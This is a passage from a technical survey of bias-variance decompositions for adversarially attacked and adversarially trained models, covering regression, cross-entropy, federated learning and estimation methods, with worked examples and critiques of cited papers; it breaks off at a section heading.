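The gain is zero if every possible label lies on the same side of the prediction, because the adversary then knows which way to push without seeing the label. This happens in the noisy version of the two-fit example, where the labels are 0.8 and 1.2. The adversarial risk is 0.169 for the lower label and 0.225 for the higher one, and their average of 0.197 is exactly the noise of 0.04 plus the earlier 0.157. For the correct model with labels 0.5 and 1.5, the residuals average zero but their average size is 0.5, and the gain is 0.10. Seeing the label therefore helps the adversary most against accurate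 models, whose predictions lie in the middle of the possible labels.

For attacks that do use the label, which Peng and Yang call "output-aware", they prove only an upper bound. Under absolute error, the risk is at most the label-blind risk plus the average size of the noise. The correct model's risk equals this bound, 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. For squared error, the corresponding bound holds up to a constant factor. A factor of 2 is enough and gives a bound of 0.52, while the actual risk is 0.36.

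Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, work out the exact risk when the features and the noise are Gaussian and the radius limits Euclidean length. Leaving out their division by the number of features, it is

s² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖ · s + ε²‖θ‖², with s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here θ₀ holds the true weights, σ² is the noise variance, and s is the standard deviation of the residual. The middle term multiplies the noise by the radius, so no rearrangement can isolate the noise. For a correct model with weights of length 1, σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, the terms are 0.25, 0.08 and 0.01, and the risk is 0.34. Two-valued noise with the same variance gave 0.36, because its mean absolute value is larger. The noise variance alone is therefore not enough to correct an adversarial bias for noise. At small radii, the middle term is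 also much larger than the last term, which would remain without noise. At a radius of 0.01, they are 0.008 and 0.0001.

The interaction even changes which model is best. In *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020) distinguish adversarial risk, measured against the noise-free target, from "adversarial prediction risk", measured against the noisy label. They describe the two as having similar properties under Gaussian noise and concentrate on the noise-free version. With independent features of unit variance, they show that the true weights minimise the noise-free risk for any radius up to √(2/π), about 0.80. Against noisy labels, the solution that Javanmard and colleagues derive is smaller than the true weights at every positive radius. In the numerical example above, the best weights are about 4% too small. So even with unlimited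 data, the model with the lowest adversarial risk against noisy labels would have some clean bias.

### The split for cross-entropy

For cross-entropy, the adversary chooses δ_D to minimise the probability that model f_D gives to the true class y. Let p_D be the model's class probabilities at its own perturbed input. The geometric mean prediction p̄ and its normalising constant Z now come from these perturbed predictions. The clean derivation holds for any set of predicted distributions, so the expected loss is still −log p̄_y − log Z, and −log Z is still the average KL divergence from p̄ to the models:

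E_D[−log p_D,y] = −log p̄_y + E_D[KL(p̄‖p_D)].

The terms on the right are the adversarial bias and the adversarial variance.

The corresponding equation 9 in Yu and colleagues' appendix contains a misprint. It repeats the left-hand side, the expected cross-entropy at the perturbed input, in place of the variance. As printed, the equation would make the adversarial bias zero for every model. The correct term is the KL divergence derived above, which also appears in the clean decomposition by Yang and colleagues that the equation extends. Yu and colleagues also write the two arguments of the cross-entropy in the wrong order, which would mean taking the logarithm of the zeros in the label vector.

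*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) states the decomposition correctly and proves it in full. The paper applies it to student models that learn from a teacher's soft labels during adversarial training. This version adds a third term, "intrinsic noise", which is the entropy of the target vector. The term is zero if the target names a single class. If the target holds the Bayes class probabilities, the term equals the entropy of the label, but the adversary then attacks the average loss over possible labels without seeing which one occurs.

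The two classifiers used earlier, which give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, show how much this matters. In logistic regression, the worst perturbation lowers the log-odds of the true class by ε times the dual norm of the weights. Suppose this product is log 3 for both models, so the adversary can multiply or divide the odds by 3.

If the true class is A, the adversary lowers the odds on A from 9 to 3 and from 1 to 1/3, giving probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The geometric mean prediction is 0.5, and the expected loss is 0.837, made up of a bias of 0.693 and a variance of 0.144. If the true class is B, the adversary raises the odds on A to 27 and 3, and the expected loss is 2.359, with a bias of 2.303 and a variance of 0.057. Without an attack, the variance was 0.112 for either class, because the geometric mean made it independent of the label. The attack makes the variance depend on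 the label again, because the adversary perturbs the predictions differently for each label.

Now let class A be the true class 80% of the time, and compare an adversary that sees each label with one that knows only this probability:

| Adversary | Noise plus bias | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.507 | 0.112 | 0.619 |
| Knows the class probabilities | 0.507 | 0.424 | 0.931 |
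| Sees the label | 1.015 | 0.126 | 1.141 |

The adversary that knows only the probabilities pushes the prediction of 0.9 up and the prediction of 0.5 down, both away from 0.8. The geometric mean stays at 0.75, so the whole increase in loss is variance. The adversary that sees the label pushes both models away from the true class, so nearly all of the increase is bias. The two models and the radius are the same in each case, so whether the increase appears as variance or bias depends on what the adversary knows.

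## What does one shared perturbation do to many models?

When every model receives the same perturbation β, the clean decomposition applies unchanged, with the models evaluated at x + β instead of x. Aboutalebi and colleagues estimate how far β moves bias and variance from their clean values.

### The first-order expansion

Let t be the noise-free target at x. The analysis assumes that the target is the same at x and x + β, that β is small enough for a straight line to approximate each model between the two points, and that β is the same for every model. Aboutalebi and colleagues do not list the last assumption, but their proof treats f̄(x + β) as the average of the predictions f_D(x + β), which is true only if every model receives the same input.

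The perturbation shifts the mean prediction by about ∇f̄ · β, so the bias becomes

(t − f̄ − ∇f̄ · β)².

For the variance, let d = f_D − f̄ be a model's deviation from the mean prediction, and let g = ∇f_D − ∇f̄ be the deviation of its gradient. At the perturbed input the model deviates from the mean by about d + g · β. Squaring this and averaging over training sets gives

variance at x + β ≈ E_D[d²] + 2E_D[d g] · β + E_D[(g · β)²].

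The first term is the clean variance. The second depends on the covariance between the models' deviations and their gradient deviations. It is positive if the models with above-average predictions also have predictions that rise faster than average in the direction of β, because the perturbation then drives the predictions apart. Aboutalebi and colleagues keep these two terms and drop the third, which is never negative. Since 2E_D[d g] is the gradient of the variance with respect to the input, their formula is the first-order Taylor expansion of the variance around the clean input.

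### Checking it on the two fits

For the fits θ = 0.6 and θ = 1.2 at x = 1, with a label of 1, we can compare the approximation with exact values:

| Shift β | Bias | Exact variance | First-order variance | Exact risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.0361 | 0.0729 | 0.0720 | 0.1090 |
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1089 | 0.1080 | 0.1090 |

The dropped term is only 0.0009 here, but in other cases it can be all of the variance. If two models agree at x but have different slopes, the first-order formula predicts no variance at x + β, even though the models disagree there. The formula can even give a negative variance. At β = −0.6 it gives −0.018 for the two fits, while the exact value is 0.0144. Curved models have further second-order terms, which can be positive or negative.

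Aboutalebi and colleagues conclude that an adversarial perturbation increases bias and can also increase variance. The table gives a counterexample to the claim about bias. A shift of 0.1 is one of the two worst shared perturbations within that radius, yet it removes almost all the bias.

Bias rises fastest when β points along (f̄ − t)∇f̄. They also say that this direction is −∇f̄, which is right only if the mean prediction is below the target. If the target were 0.8, lowering the input by 0.1 would move the mean prediction from 0.9 to 0.81 and nearly eliminate the bias.

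A more basic problem is that their direction for raising the variance is d g for an individual model, the product of its deviations from the average prediction and the average slope. This direction changes with the training set, while the formula requires one β for all the models. Suppose three equally likely models predict 0.6, 0.7 and 1.4 at x, with slopes of 0.7, 1.1 and 1.2. Their rule would raise the input for the first and third models, where d g is positive, and lower it for the second, where d g is negative. Lowering the input by 0.1 for all three would reduce the variance from 0.127 to 0.116, while raising it by 0.1 would increase the variance to 0.138. The correct shared direction is the average of d g over the models. The conflict does not arise with only two equally likely models, because their deviations are opposites and d g is the same for both.

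For cross-entropy, the variance −log Z changes by −∇log Z · β to first order. A shared perturbation can change this variance even if it shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount. This happened when an attack divided or multiplied the odds of the two earlier classifiers by 3.

### Simulations and image classifiers

Aboutalebi and colleagues tested the regression formula on a noisy linear target with two input features. They trained a network with 100 hidden units under five seeds and attacked it with FGSM, a single-step attack. Bias and variance both rose as the perturbation grew. Perturbing along their bias direction changed the bias most, while perturbing along their variance direction changed the variance but had little effect on the bias.

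Both quantities also rose in a classification problem with 50 features. The two classes had means of 0 and 10 and unit variance. If this is true of each feature, the class centres are about 71 standard deviations apart, which makes the problem far easier than a realistic one. FGSM computes its perturbation from a particular network's gradient. If each network received its own perturbation, as is usual, these tests did not satisfy the assumption of a shared β.

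The larger experiments trained four image classifiers, three ResNets and MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five seeds each. As the test perturbation grew, accuracy fell, and the variance of accuracy rose and then fell. The variance of the loss kept rising in almost all cases. Aboutalebi and colleagues explain that under extreme perturbations every network has almost zero accuracy, so accuracy can differ little between networks. The loss has no upper limit, because a network can always become more confident in a wrong answer. Adversarial training slowed the fall in accuracy and reduced the variance.

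These variances differ from the variance in the decomposition in two ways. They come from five seeds on one dataset, so they include the randomness of training but not the choice of training set. They are also computed from one overall accuracy score per network. If one network is right on only the first half of the test images and another on only the second half, both score 50% and the variance of accuracy is zero, even though they are right on different images.

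*Adversarial Variance Attacks*, a later paper by the same group (Aboutalebi, Shafiee and colleagues), does vary the training data. It trains two networks on separate halves of the training set and averages over three random splits. On adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, a 20-step projected gradient descent attack left accuracy at 36.5% and variance at 7.3, in units the paper does not state. Perturbations chosen to raise variance left accuracy at 69.1% and variance at 29.5, so the perturbations that made the networks disagree more caused fewer errors.

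Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, avoid the first-order approximation by writing the expected squared loss at a shared perturbed input as the exact sum of "vulnerability" and "diversity", which are the bias and variance at that input. They trained 54 small networks for each of three image datasets, varying the architecture, data transformation and regularisation, and attacked groups of them. The variance was about a tenth of the loss. As the attack progressed, the variance rose and then fell on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). On CIFAR-10 the pattern depended on the type of network and the regularisation. Much of this variance may come from the deliberate differences between networks, so it does not measure sensitivity to the training set.

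Yao and colleagues also argue that an attacker cannot maximise vulnerability and diversity together, but the identity does not require one to fall when the other rises. For example, with a target of 0.8, raising the input by 0.1 increases both the bias and the variance of the two fits.

### Fed_BVA

In federated learning, many clients train copies of a model on their own private data, and a server combines the copies. The standard method, FedAvg, averages the copies' weights, sends the result back to the clients and repeats. In *Adversarial Robustness through Bias Variance Decomposition* (2022), Zhou, Wu and colleagues treat each client's model as if it were trained on a random draw of the training set. Their method, Fed_BVA, uses disagreement between the client models to generate examples for adversarial training.

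The server holds a small set of labelled examples: 64 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 30 for CIFAR-10 and 60 for CIFAR-100. For each example x, it looks for a perturbed version x̂ within the permitted radius that solves

maximise B(x̂; w₁, …, w_K) + λV(x̂; w₁, …, w_K).

Here w₁ to w_K are the weights of the K client models, B and V are estimates of bias and variance across those models, and λ is 0.01 in all the experiments. Every client receives the same perturbed examples and trains on them along with its own clean data. This requires much less computation from the clients than generating adversarial examples themselves.

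Zhou, Wu and colleagues start from Domingos's general form, but their estimates for cross-entropy do not separate bias from variance. Their B is the average of the clients' losses, which is the whole expected loss. Their V is the entropy of the arithmetic mean prediction, which can be large even when the clients agree. If every client gives two classes equal probability, V is at its maximum of 0.693. For the classifiers that predict 0.9 and 0.5, V is 0.611, of which 0.509 is the average entropy of the individual predictions and 0.102 comes from disagreement.

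The client models are also not independent draws, because in each round they all start from the same global weights and train on the same server examples. Only ten clients take part in each round on the MNIST datasets, and four on the CIFAR datasets.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues compare Fed_BVA with several alternatives. FedAvg_AT also sends perturbed server examples to the clients, but generates them from the aggregated model. Fed_Bias uses only B, and Fed_Variance uses only V. In EAT, each client generates adversarial examples from its own data. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly under a 20-step projected gradient descent attack. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on the MNIST datasets and 16/255 on the CIFAR datasets. "Skewed" means that each client had at most two classes.

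| Training method | MNIST | MNIST, skewed | Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, skewed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 26.7 | 15.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| FedAvg_AT | 51.2 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Fed_Bias | 58.3 | 39.4 | 15.9 | 11.5 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| Fed_Variance | 57.2 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| Fed_BVA | 61.3 | 46.9 | 18.0 | 9.3 | 10.4 | 6.2 |
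| EAT | 81.1 | 41.5 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 56.1 | 18.8 |
| EAT + Fed_BVA | 82.1 | 67.0 | 22.6 | 10.6 | 56.4 | 21.1 |

Fed_BVA improves on FedAvg everywhere. Clean accuracy drops only slightly, except on skewed Fashion-MNIST, where it falls from 80.4% to 71.0%. On CIFAR-10, however, Fed_BVA gives almost no protection, and most of the robustness comes from adversarial training on the clients.

With cross-entropy, comparing Fed_BVA with Fed_Bias tests only the added entropy term and does not isolate variance, because Fed_Bias already maximises the whole expected loss, including the part due to disagreement among the models. The gains from adding the entropy term are uncertain. On MNIST, Fed_BVA's advantage is 3.0 points, and the reported spreads are ±2.0 and ±3.6. On skewed Fashion-MNIST, adding the term lowers accuracy.

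A smaller MNIST experiment with squared loss does use the standard bias and variance. Accuracy under FGSM was 60.1% without perturbed examples, 71.1% with examples perturbed using either bias or variance alone, and 71.2% using both. Combining the terms added almost nothing, which is not surprising because variance had a weight of only λ = 0.01. Its weight in the squared-loss decomposition is 1, which the experiment did not test.

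Zhou, Wu and colleagues also tried giving each client its own perturbed examples, computed from that client's model. This gave 43.6% accuracy on MNIST under the 20-step attack, compared with 45.0% for shared examples. They don't report the spread for either figure.

### Averaging the client models

Averaging can itself reduce the damage from a shared perturbation. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, prove that if n independently trained models are averaged, the expected squared error at a perturbed input x′ is

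‖y − f̄(x′)‖² + (1/n) · E_D‖f_D(x′) − f̄(x′)‖².

Averaging n independent models leaves the bias unchanged because the average has the same mean prediction as a single model. It also divides the variance by n. The models' deviations are uncorrelated, so their sum has n times the variance of one deviation, and dividing that sum by n divides its variance by n².

The result requires x′ to be fixed independently of the models, and an adversary that knows about the averaging can choose a different x′. Shifts of 0.1 and −0.1 are equally damaging to a single draw from the two fits. Averaging ten independent draws lowers the risk from 0.109 to 0.011 for the upward shift, but only to 0.043 for the downward shift, which causes more bias. The adversary would therefore choose the downward shift, and averaging more models could never bring the risk below 0.036.

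Client models that share a starting point and some training data are unlikely to be independent. If each model has variance V and each pair has covariance C, the variance of their average is

V/n + (1 − 1/n)C.

If ten models each have variance V and the covariance C between any two is half of V, averaging them leaves 55% of the variance, compared with 10% if the covariance were zero. *Understanding and Improving Model Averaging in Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2023) includes this covariance in its decomposition of the averaged model's error on clean inputs. The decomposition also separates a client's bias on its own data from its bias on data held only by other clients.

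Zhou, Lin and colleagues add an error term because FedAvg averages weights, while the variance argument averages outputs. The two are the same for a linear model but can differ for a network with several layers. For example, the models f(x) = abx with (a, b) = (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both output x, but averaging their weights gives a = b = 1.25 and an output of 1.5625x. They show that the discrepancy shrinks with the square of the largest distance between a client's weights and the average.

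In a CIFAR-10 experiment, ten clients held roughly two classes each. The covariance between the models was small, but the bias on other clients' data became a main source of error after the early rounds. Adding more clients to the average helped less and less. Very different client datasets can therefore make the models less correlated but still limit the benefit of averaging, because they increase the bias.

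Li and colleagues tested the effect of averaging under attack by generating perturbations on a separate model and applying them to a federated one. They split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and varied how many the server averaged in each round. Perturbations that fooled the separate model were less likely to fool the federated model when the server averaged more clients. The rank correlation between the number of clients averaged and the success rate was between −0.71 and −0.83 in four experiments. This agrees with the variance argument but does not test it directly, because they measured success rates, not variance. The separate model had also trained on some or all of the clients' data, so the perturbations were not independent of the federated model.

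## How are adversarial bias and variance estimated?

Adversarial bias and variance are averages over all possible training sets, but researchers usually have only one. Yu and colleagues split that set into parts, train a model on each part, and estimate the variance from how much the models disagree.

### Algorithm 1

The procedure, Algorithm 1 in their appendix, has five steps:

1. Split the training set at random into N disjoint parts.
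2. Train one model on each part by adversarial training.
3. For each test input, attack each model separately and record its class probabilities at its own perturbed input.
4. Compute the sample variance of these N predictions.
5. Repeat with K random splits and average the K variances.

If g_j is model j's prediction and ĝ is the average of the N predictions, step 4 computes

(1/(N − 1)) · Σ_j ‖g_j − ĝ‖².

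Averaging this over test inputs gives the estimated adversarial variance. The estimated adversarial bias is the average squared error of all the models under attack, minus that variance. With a perturbation radius of zero, the same procedure estimates clean bias and variance. The test radius doesn't have to match the training radius, so one set of models can be evaluated under a range of attacks.

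For image classifiers, Yu and colleagues use N = 2. Then ĝ is the midpoint of the two predictions, ½‖g₁ − g₂‖ from each. Their squared distances from ĝ sum to ½‖g₁ − g₂‖², and the divisor N − 1 is 1, so the variance estimate is half the squared distance between the predictions.

The divisor N − 1 corrects for using ĝ in place of the true mean prediction. Predictions lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so dividing by N would underestimate the variance. With two models, it would give half the true variance on average.

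Suppose a test image belongs to the first of three classes, and the two models make these predictions under attack:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

The two models' predictions differ by 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2. The squares of these differences add up to 0.24, and half of that, 0.12, is the variance estimate. Subtracting it from the models' average error of 0.62 gives a bias estimate of 0.50.

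The error of the average prediction, 0.56, is a simpler estimate of the bias but is too high on average, because an average of two models still has half the variance of a single model. Here the excess is 0.06, half the single-model variance of 0.12.

### The noise in a two-model estimate

An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in a single experiment. For the fits 0.6 and 1.2 with a radius of 0.1, the adversarial variance is 0.152. Two random training sets lead to the same fit half the time, which gives a variance estimate of zero. Otherwise, the predictions are 0.54 and 1.32, and the estimate is 0.304. The bias estimate is −0.147 whenever the fits differ, although the true bias is 0.005.

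Averaging over thousands of test images reduces this noise, but the same two models make all the predictions, so an unusual model can affect the estimate for every image. Averaging over more splits also helps. Yang and colleagues use three splits in their estimator for clean inputs, which Yu and colleagues extend. But the splits reuse the same images, so their estimates are correlated, and more splits cannot remove the error from using one particular dataset.

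Yang and colleagues checked how large the remaining error was by dividing their data into two parts and running the whole procedure on each. The two results differed by 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance, averaged over network widths. This is reassuring for clean predictions of normally trained networks, but the comparison doesn't directly test adversarial variance, which also depends on the attack.

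### Training on half the data

Yu and colleagues mention in a footnote that they split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in two, leaving 25,000 for each model. Their estimates therefore describe networks trained on half the data. The effect can be large. For example, if a model averages n noisy measurements, halving n doubles its variance. In adversarial training, fewer images are easier to fit, so the smaller dataset probably also raises the robust interpolation threshold, the radius at which the model can no longer fit its perturbed training data.

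Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ensembling over Classifiers* that training on disjoint parts of a dataset cannot measure the bias and variance of a model trained on all of it. They also ask whether the network should be made smaller when its training set is. Their alternative is the bootstrap, which creates new training sets of the original size by sampling from the dataset with replacement. Each bootstrap sample contains duplicates and leaves out about 37% of the original images, so it is not equivalent to a new draw from the data distribution.

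Repeating the bootstrap corrects for part of the difference. The method draws B samples from the dataset, then B more from each of those. Comparing the two levels shows how much one round of resampling distorts the estimate. If the first level gives a bias of 0.30 and the second gives 0.36, resampling seems to have raised the bias by a factor of 1.2, so the corrected estimate is 0.30/1.2 = 0.25. With B = 10, this requires training 110 models (10 + 100).

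### Changing only the seed

Retraining on the full dataset with new seeds avoids halving the data or duplicating examples, but it counts the variance between training sets as bias. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* gives the exact size of this error for any loss in that family. For cross-entropy, the missing variance is the average KL divergence from the overall geometric mean of the predictions to each training set's geometric mean over seeds. If two equally likely training sets have seed-averaged predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 for class A, changing only the seed misses a variance of 0.112 on average. The result also applies under attack, when each model predicts on its own perturbed input.

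Gupta and colleagues measured how much this matters for clean inputs. They split CIFAR-10 into 50 parts of 1,000 images, and separately into 20 parts of 2,500, to compute the true bias and variance for training sets of those sizes. The seed-only and bootstrap methods both overestimated the bias and underestimated the variance, but the bootstrap came much closer. Its bias estimate was more accurate than its variance estimate, so they suggest estimating the variance as the total error minus the bootstrap bias.

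The seed-only method did better in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022). On a small simulated problem, new seeds and bootstrapping both gave practical approximations to the variance over 64 independent training sets. The CIFAR-10 result is the better guide for image classifiers.

A related mistake is to hold the training inputs fixed and redraw only their labels. This "fixed-design" variance leaves out the variation from sampling the inputs. Yang and colleagues call it smaller than the full variance in one place and larger in another, but by the law of total variance it cannot be larger on average.

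The spread of test accuracy between training runs is a different quantity. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) proves that, in expectation, this spread overstates how much the networks' true error rates vary. For networks trained to convergence, the variance of the true error rate was about a twentieth of the variance of test accuracy.

### When the attack misses the worst perturbation

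Algorithm 1 assumes that we can find each model's worst perturbation. Yu and colleagues approximate it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, each 0.15 times the radius. If the attack falls short, the measured risk can only be too low, apart from sampling error, but bias and variance can each move in either direction. Suppose an attack with a permitted radius of 0.1 moves the input only half as far as it could:

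| Fits | Attack | Bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.2 | Halfway | 0.0072 | 0.1190 | 0.1263 |
| 0.6 and 1.2 | Worst case | 0.0049 | 0.1521 | 0.1570 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | Halfway | 0.1122 | 0.0090 | 0.1213 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | Worst case | 0.1369 | 0.0081 | 0.1450 |

For the first pair, the weak attack overstates bias and understates variance. For the second pair, it does the reverse.

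An unreliable attack can also make identical models appear to vary. Suppose every training set leads to θ = 0.6, but the attack works on only half of the models. Their predictions at x = 1 are then 0.54 or 0.60, and the estimated variance is 0.0009 on average instead of zero. A simple check is to attack the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, because any spread in its predictions comes from the attack.

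The attack should also maximise the loss being decomposed. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, while squared error also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If class 1 is correct, the prediction (0.38, 0.31, 0.31) has a higher cross-entropy than (0.40, 0.60, 0), but its squared error is lower, at 0.58 compared with 0.72. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the first prediction, when a decomposition of squared error needs the second.

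For the same reason, a stronger test of accuracy does not necessarily estimate bias and variance better. AutoAttack, a widely used combination of several attacks by Croce and Hein, looks for any perturbation that makes the model choose the wrong class, and it can stop once it finds one, even if another perturbation would give a larger loss. For the decomposition, we can run several attacks from several starting points and keep the perturbation with the highest squared error for each model and image. Adding more attacks can never lower the measured risk. If doing so noticeably changes the bias or variance, the earlier search was too weak.

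### Separating label noise

With one label per test image, Algorithm 1 includes label noise in the bias. If each image has several independent labels, we can estimate the noise on clean inputs by writing each label as a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and zeros elsewhere, then computing the sample variance of these vectors. This variance is the average of half the squared distance between each pair of vectors, which is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. For squared loss, the noise is therefore the probability that two annotators disagree.

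Suppose ten people label an image, and eight choose class 1, one chooses class 2 and one chooses class 3. Of the 45 possible pairs of annotators, 17 disagree, so the estimated noise is 17/45 = 0.378. Suppose also that two models make the clean predictions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Their average error over all ten labels is 0.66, and subtracting their variance of 0.12 leaves 0.54 for noise and bias together. Subtracting the noise gives a bias of 0.162. If we had only a single label, for class 1, we would have reported a bias of 0.50.

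The CIFAR-10H dataset has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, which makes this calculation possible without training more models. But the annotators' disagreement is a good estimate of the noise only if the original labels came from a similar process.

Under attack, subtracting the noise is valid only if the adversary does not see the individual label. We can use the annotators' label frequencies to estimate the Bayes class probabilities, then choose each perturbation to maximise the average loss weighted by those estimates. We can then separate the noise as before. If the adversary does see the label, we have to repeat the attack for each class the annotators chose and weight the results by how often they chose it. This estimates the average adversarial risk over possible labels but does not isolate the bias.

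For cross-entropy, the noise is the entropy of the label, and estimates of it from a few labels are too low on average. For example, if two classes are equally likely, the entropy is 0.693. Two labels agree half the time, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise the estimate is 0.693, so the average is 0.347.

### Why cross-entropy estimates are biased

A similar problem affects the variance for cross-entropy, even with perfect labels. Let p̂ be the geometric mean prediction of M independently trained models, and let Ẑ be its normalising constant. The estimated variance is −log Ẑ. Splitting the average divergence from the true geometric mean p̄ to the M models, and then averaging over possible sets of models, gives

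true variance = E[−log Ẑ] + E[KL(p̄‖p̂)].

The last term, the expected shortfall, is never negative, so the variance estimate is too low on average. The models' average loss has no such error, so subtracting the variance estimate from it makes the bias estimate too high by the same amount.

Under squared loss, the corresponding shortfall is always 1/M of the variance, and dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects it. For cross-entropy, the shortfall depends on the distribution of predictions. If models are equally likely to give class A a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, the true variance is 0.112 and two models give an average estimate of 0.056, so doubling the estimate corrects it exactly. If instead 90% of training sets lead to a probability of 0.5 and the other 10% to 0.9999, the true variance is 0.289 and two models give an average estimate of 0.061. Doubling that gives 0.122, which is less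 than half the true variance.

Gruber and Buettner compute the same estimate directly from the scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. The variance estimate is the average of log Σ exp(score) over the models, minus the same function of their average scores. This is convenient but has the same shortfall, as they acknowledge. The shortfall equals the variance of the average of independent models' scores. They prove that this variance does not rise when the number of models doubles, and that it tends to zero as the number grows.

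Yang and colleagues reduce the shortfall by pooling the log-probabilities of the models from all splits into one geometric mean. With five parts per split, increasing the number of splits from one to four raised the estimated variance and lowered the estimated bias, but the shapes of the curves changed little. Yu and colleagues use this method for adversarially trained networks. Even unlimited splits would leave some shortfall, because all the models come from one dataset. The repeated bootstrap of Gupta and colleagues approximately corrects for this.

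*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) extends the estimators to generative models. It uses losses called kernel scores to obtain a bias-variance decomposition from samples of a model's output.

### Counting the training runs

Algorithm 1 requires N × K models at each training radius to produce one curve over perturbation radii. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues vary the radius from 0 to 20/255, which makes 21 radii in steps of 1/255. They don't state K, the number of splits, but with N = 2, one split would take 42 training runs and three would take 126. The repeated bootstrap with B = 10 would take 2,310 runs, each on a full-sized training set.

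Adversarial training also increases the compute needed for each run. Yu and colleagues use a 10-step attack during training, so each update needs about 11 gradient computations instead of one. The 126 runs, six of them without an attack, would therefore take about as much compute as 663 ordinary training runs on the full dataset.

Testing takes much less computation than training. Training one network for 200 epochs on 25,000 images requires about 55 million gradient computations, counting each image separately. A 20-step attack on 10,000 test images adds 0.2 million, or less than 0.4%. Ten attacks of 100 steps each, from different starting points, would add about 18%. Strengthening the attack adds far less computation than training a second pair of models, which would double the total.

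## How do bias and variance change as adversarial training gets stronger?

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images, and the drop in accuracy grows with the perturbation radius used in training. Yu and colleagues split this added error into bias and variance and found that most of it is bias.

### Clean test images

Their main experiment trained WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, on CIFAR-10, with training radii from 0 to 20/255. Colour values in image files are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the usual radius of 8/255 lets the adversary change each value by up to eight. They also trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. They trained for 200 passes through the data and generated the perturbations with a ten-step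 attack.

On clean test images, bias rose steadily with the training radius and made up most of the error. Variance rose to a peak near the robust interpolation threshold and then fell. Yu and colleagues put this threshold at the radius where the error on perturbed training images first exceeds 2%. The same pattern appeared across the datasets.

Below the threshold, the measurements imply that most of the error on clean test images comes from bias, so averaging many networks trained on different samples would leave most of it in place. This is surprising because each network classifies almost all of its perturbed training images correctly but still makes many mistakes on clean test images. That looks like overfitting, which the classical account attributes to variance.

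Label noise can't explain the rise in bias, because it adds the same amount at every training radius.

Beyond the peak in variance, variance falls while bias keeps rising. Networks trained on different halves of the data then make more similar predictions, but their average prediction is further from the label. So low variance at a large training radius doesn't mean the network has learned the task well.

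### Perturbed test images

Yu and colleagues also measured bias and variance on perturbed test images, attacking each network separately at several test radii. At small test radii, bias still rises with the training radius. As the test radius grows, this trend eventually reverses, and variance comes to fall across the whole range of training radii, with no peak.

A simple example shows why the bias curve can turn over. Suppose that the label is 1 and that three training methods give clean predictions of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Stronger adversarial training makes the clean prediction worse but also makes it less sensitive: the adversary can lower the three predictions by 5, 2.5 and 1 times the test radius. There is no variance, so the squared errors are all bias:

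| Test radius | Ordinary training | Weak adversarial training | Strong adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.0506 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 | 0.2500 | 0.1225 | 0.0900 |

As adversarial training gets stronger across each row, bias rises on clean test inputs, falls and then rises at a test radius of 0.05, and falls at 0.1. Every row uses the same training methods, so whether adversarial training raises or lowers bias depends on the test radius.

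Variance under attack can be very large for networks without adversarial training, because an attack may push different networks towards different wrong classes. If two networks each put all their probability on a different wrong class, the squared distance between their predictions is 2 and the variance estimate is 1. If they both put it on the same wrong class, the estimate is 0. Networks that barely respond to the perturbation cannot diverge as much in this way.

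Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, found a similar contrast between clean and perturbed images. Liu trained ResNet-18 on two halves of CIFAR-10 at radii from 1/255 to 20/255 and tested it with a ten-step attack at 8/255. With cross-entropy training, clean bias rose steadily, while clean variance rose and then fell. Adversarial bias fell quickly as the training radius increased from its smallest values, then levelled off. Liu describes adversarial variance inconsistently, first comparing its curve to that of clean bias, which rises, and then saying that it shrinks as the training radius grows. The second description agrees with Yu and colleagues.

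### Corrupted test images

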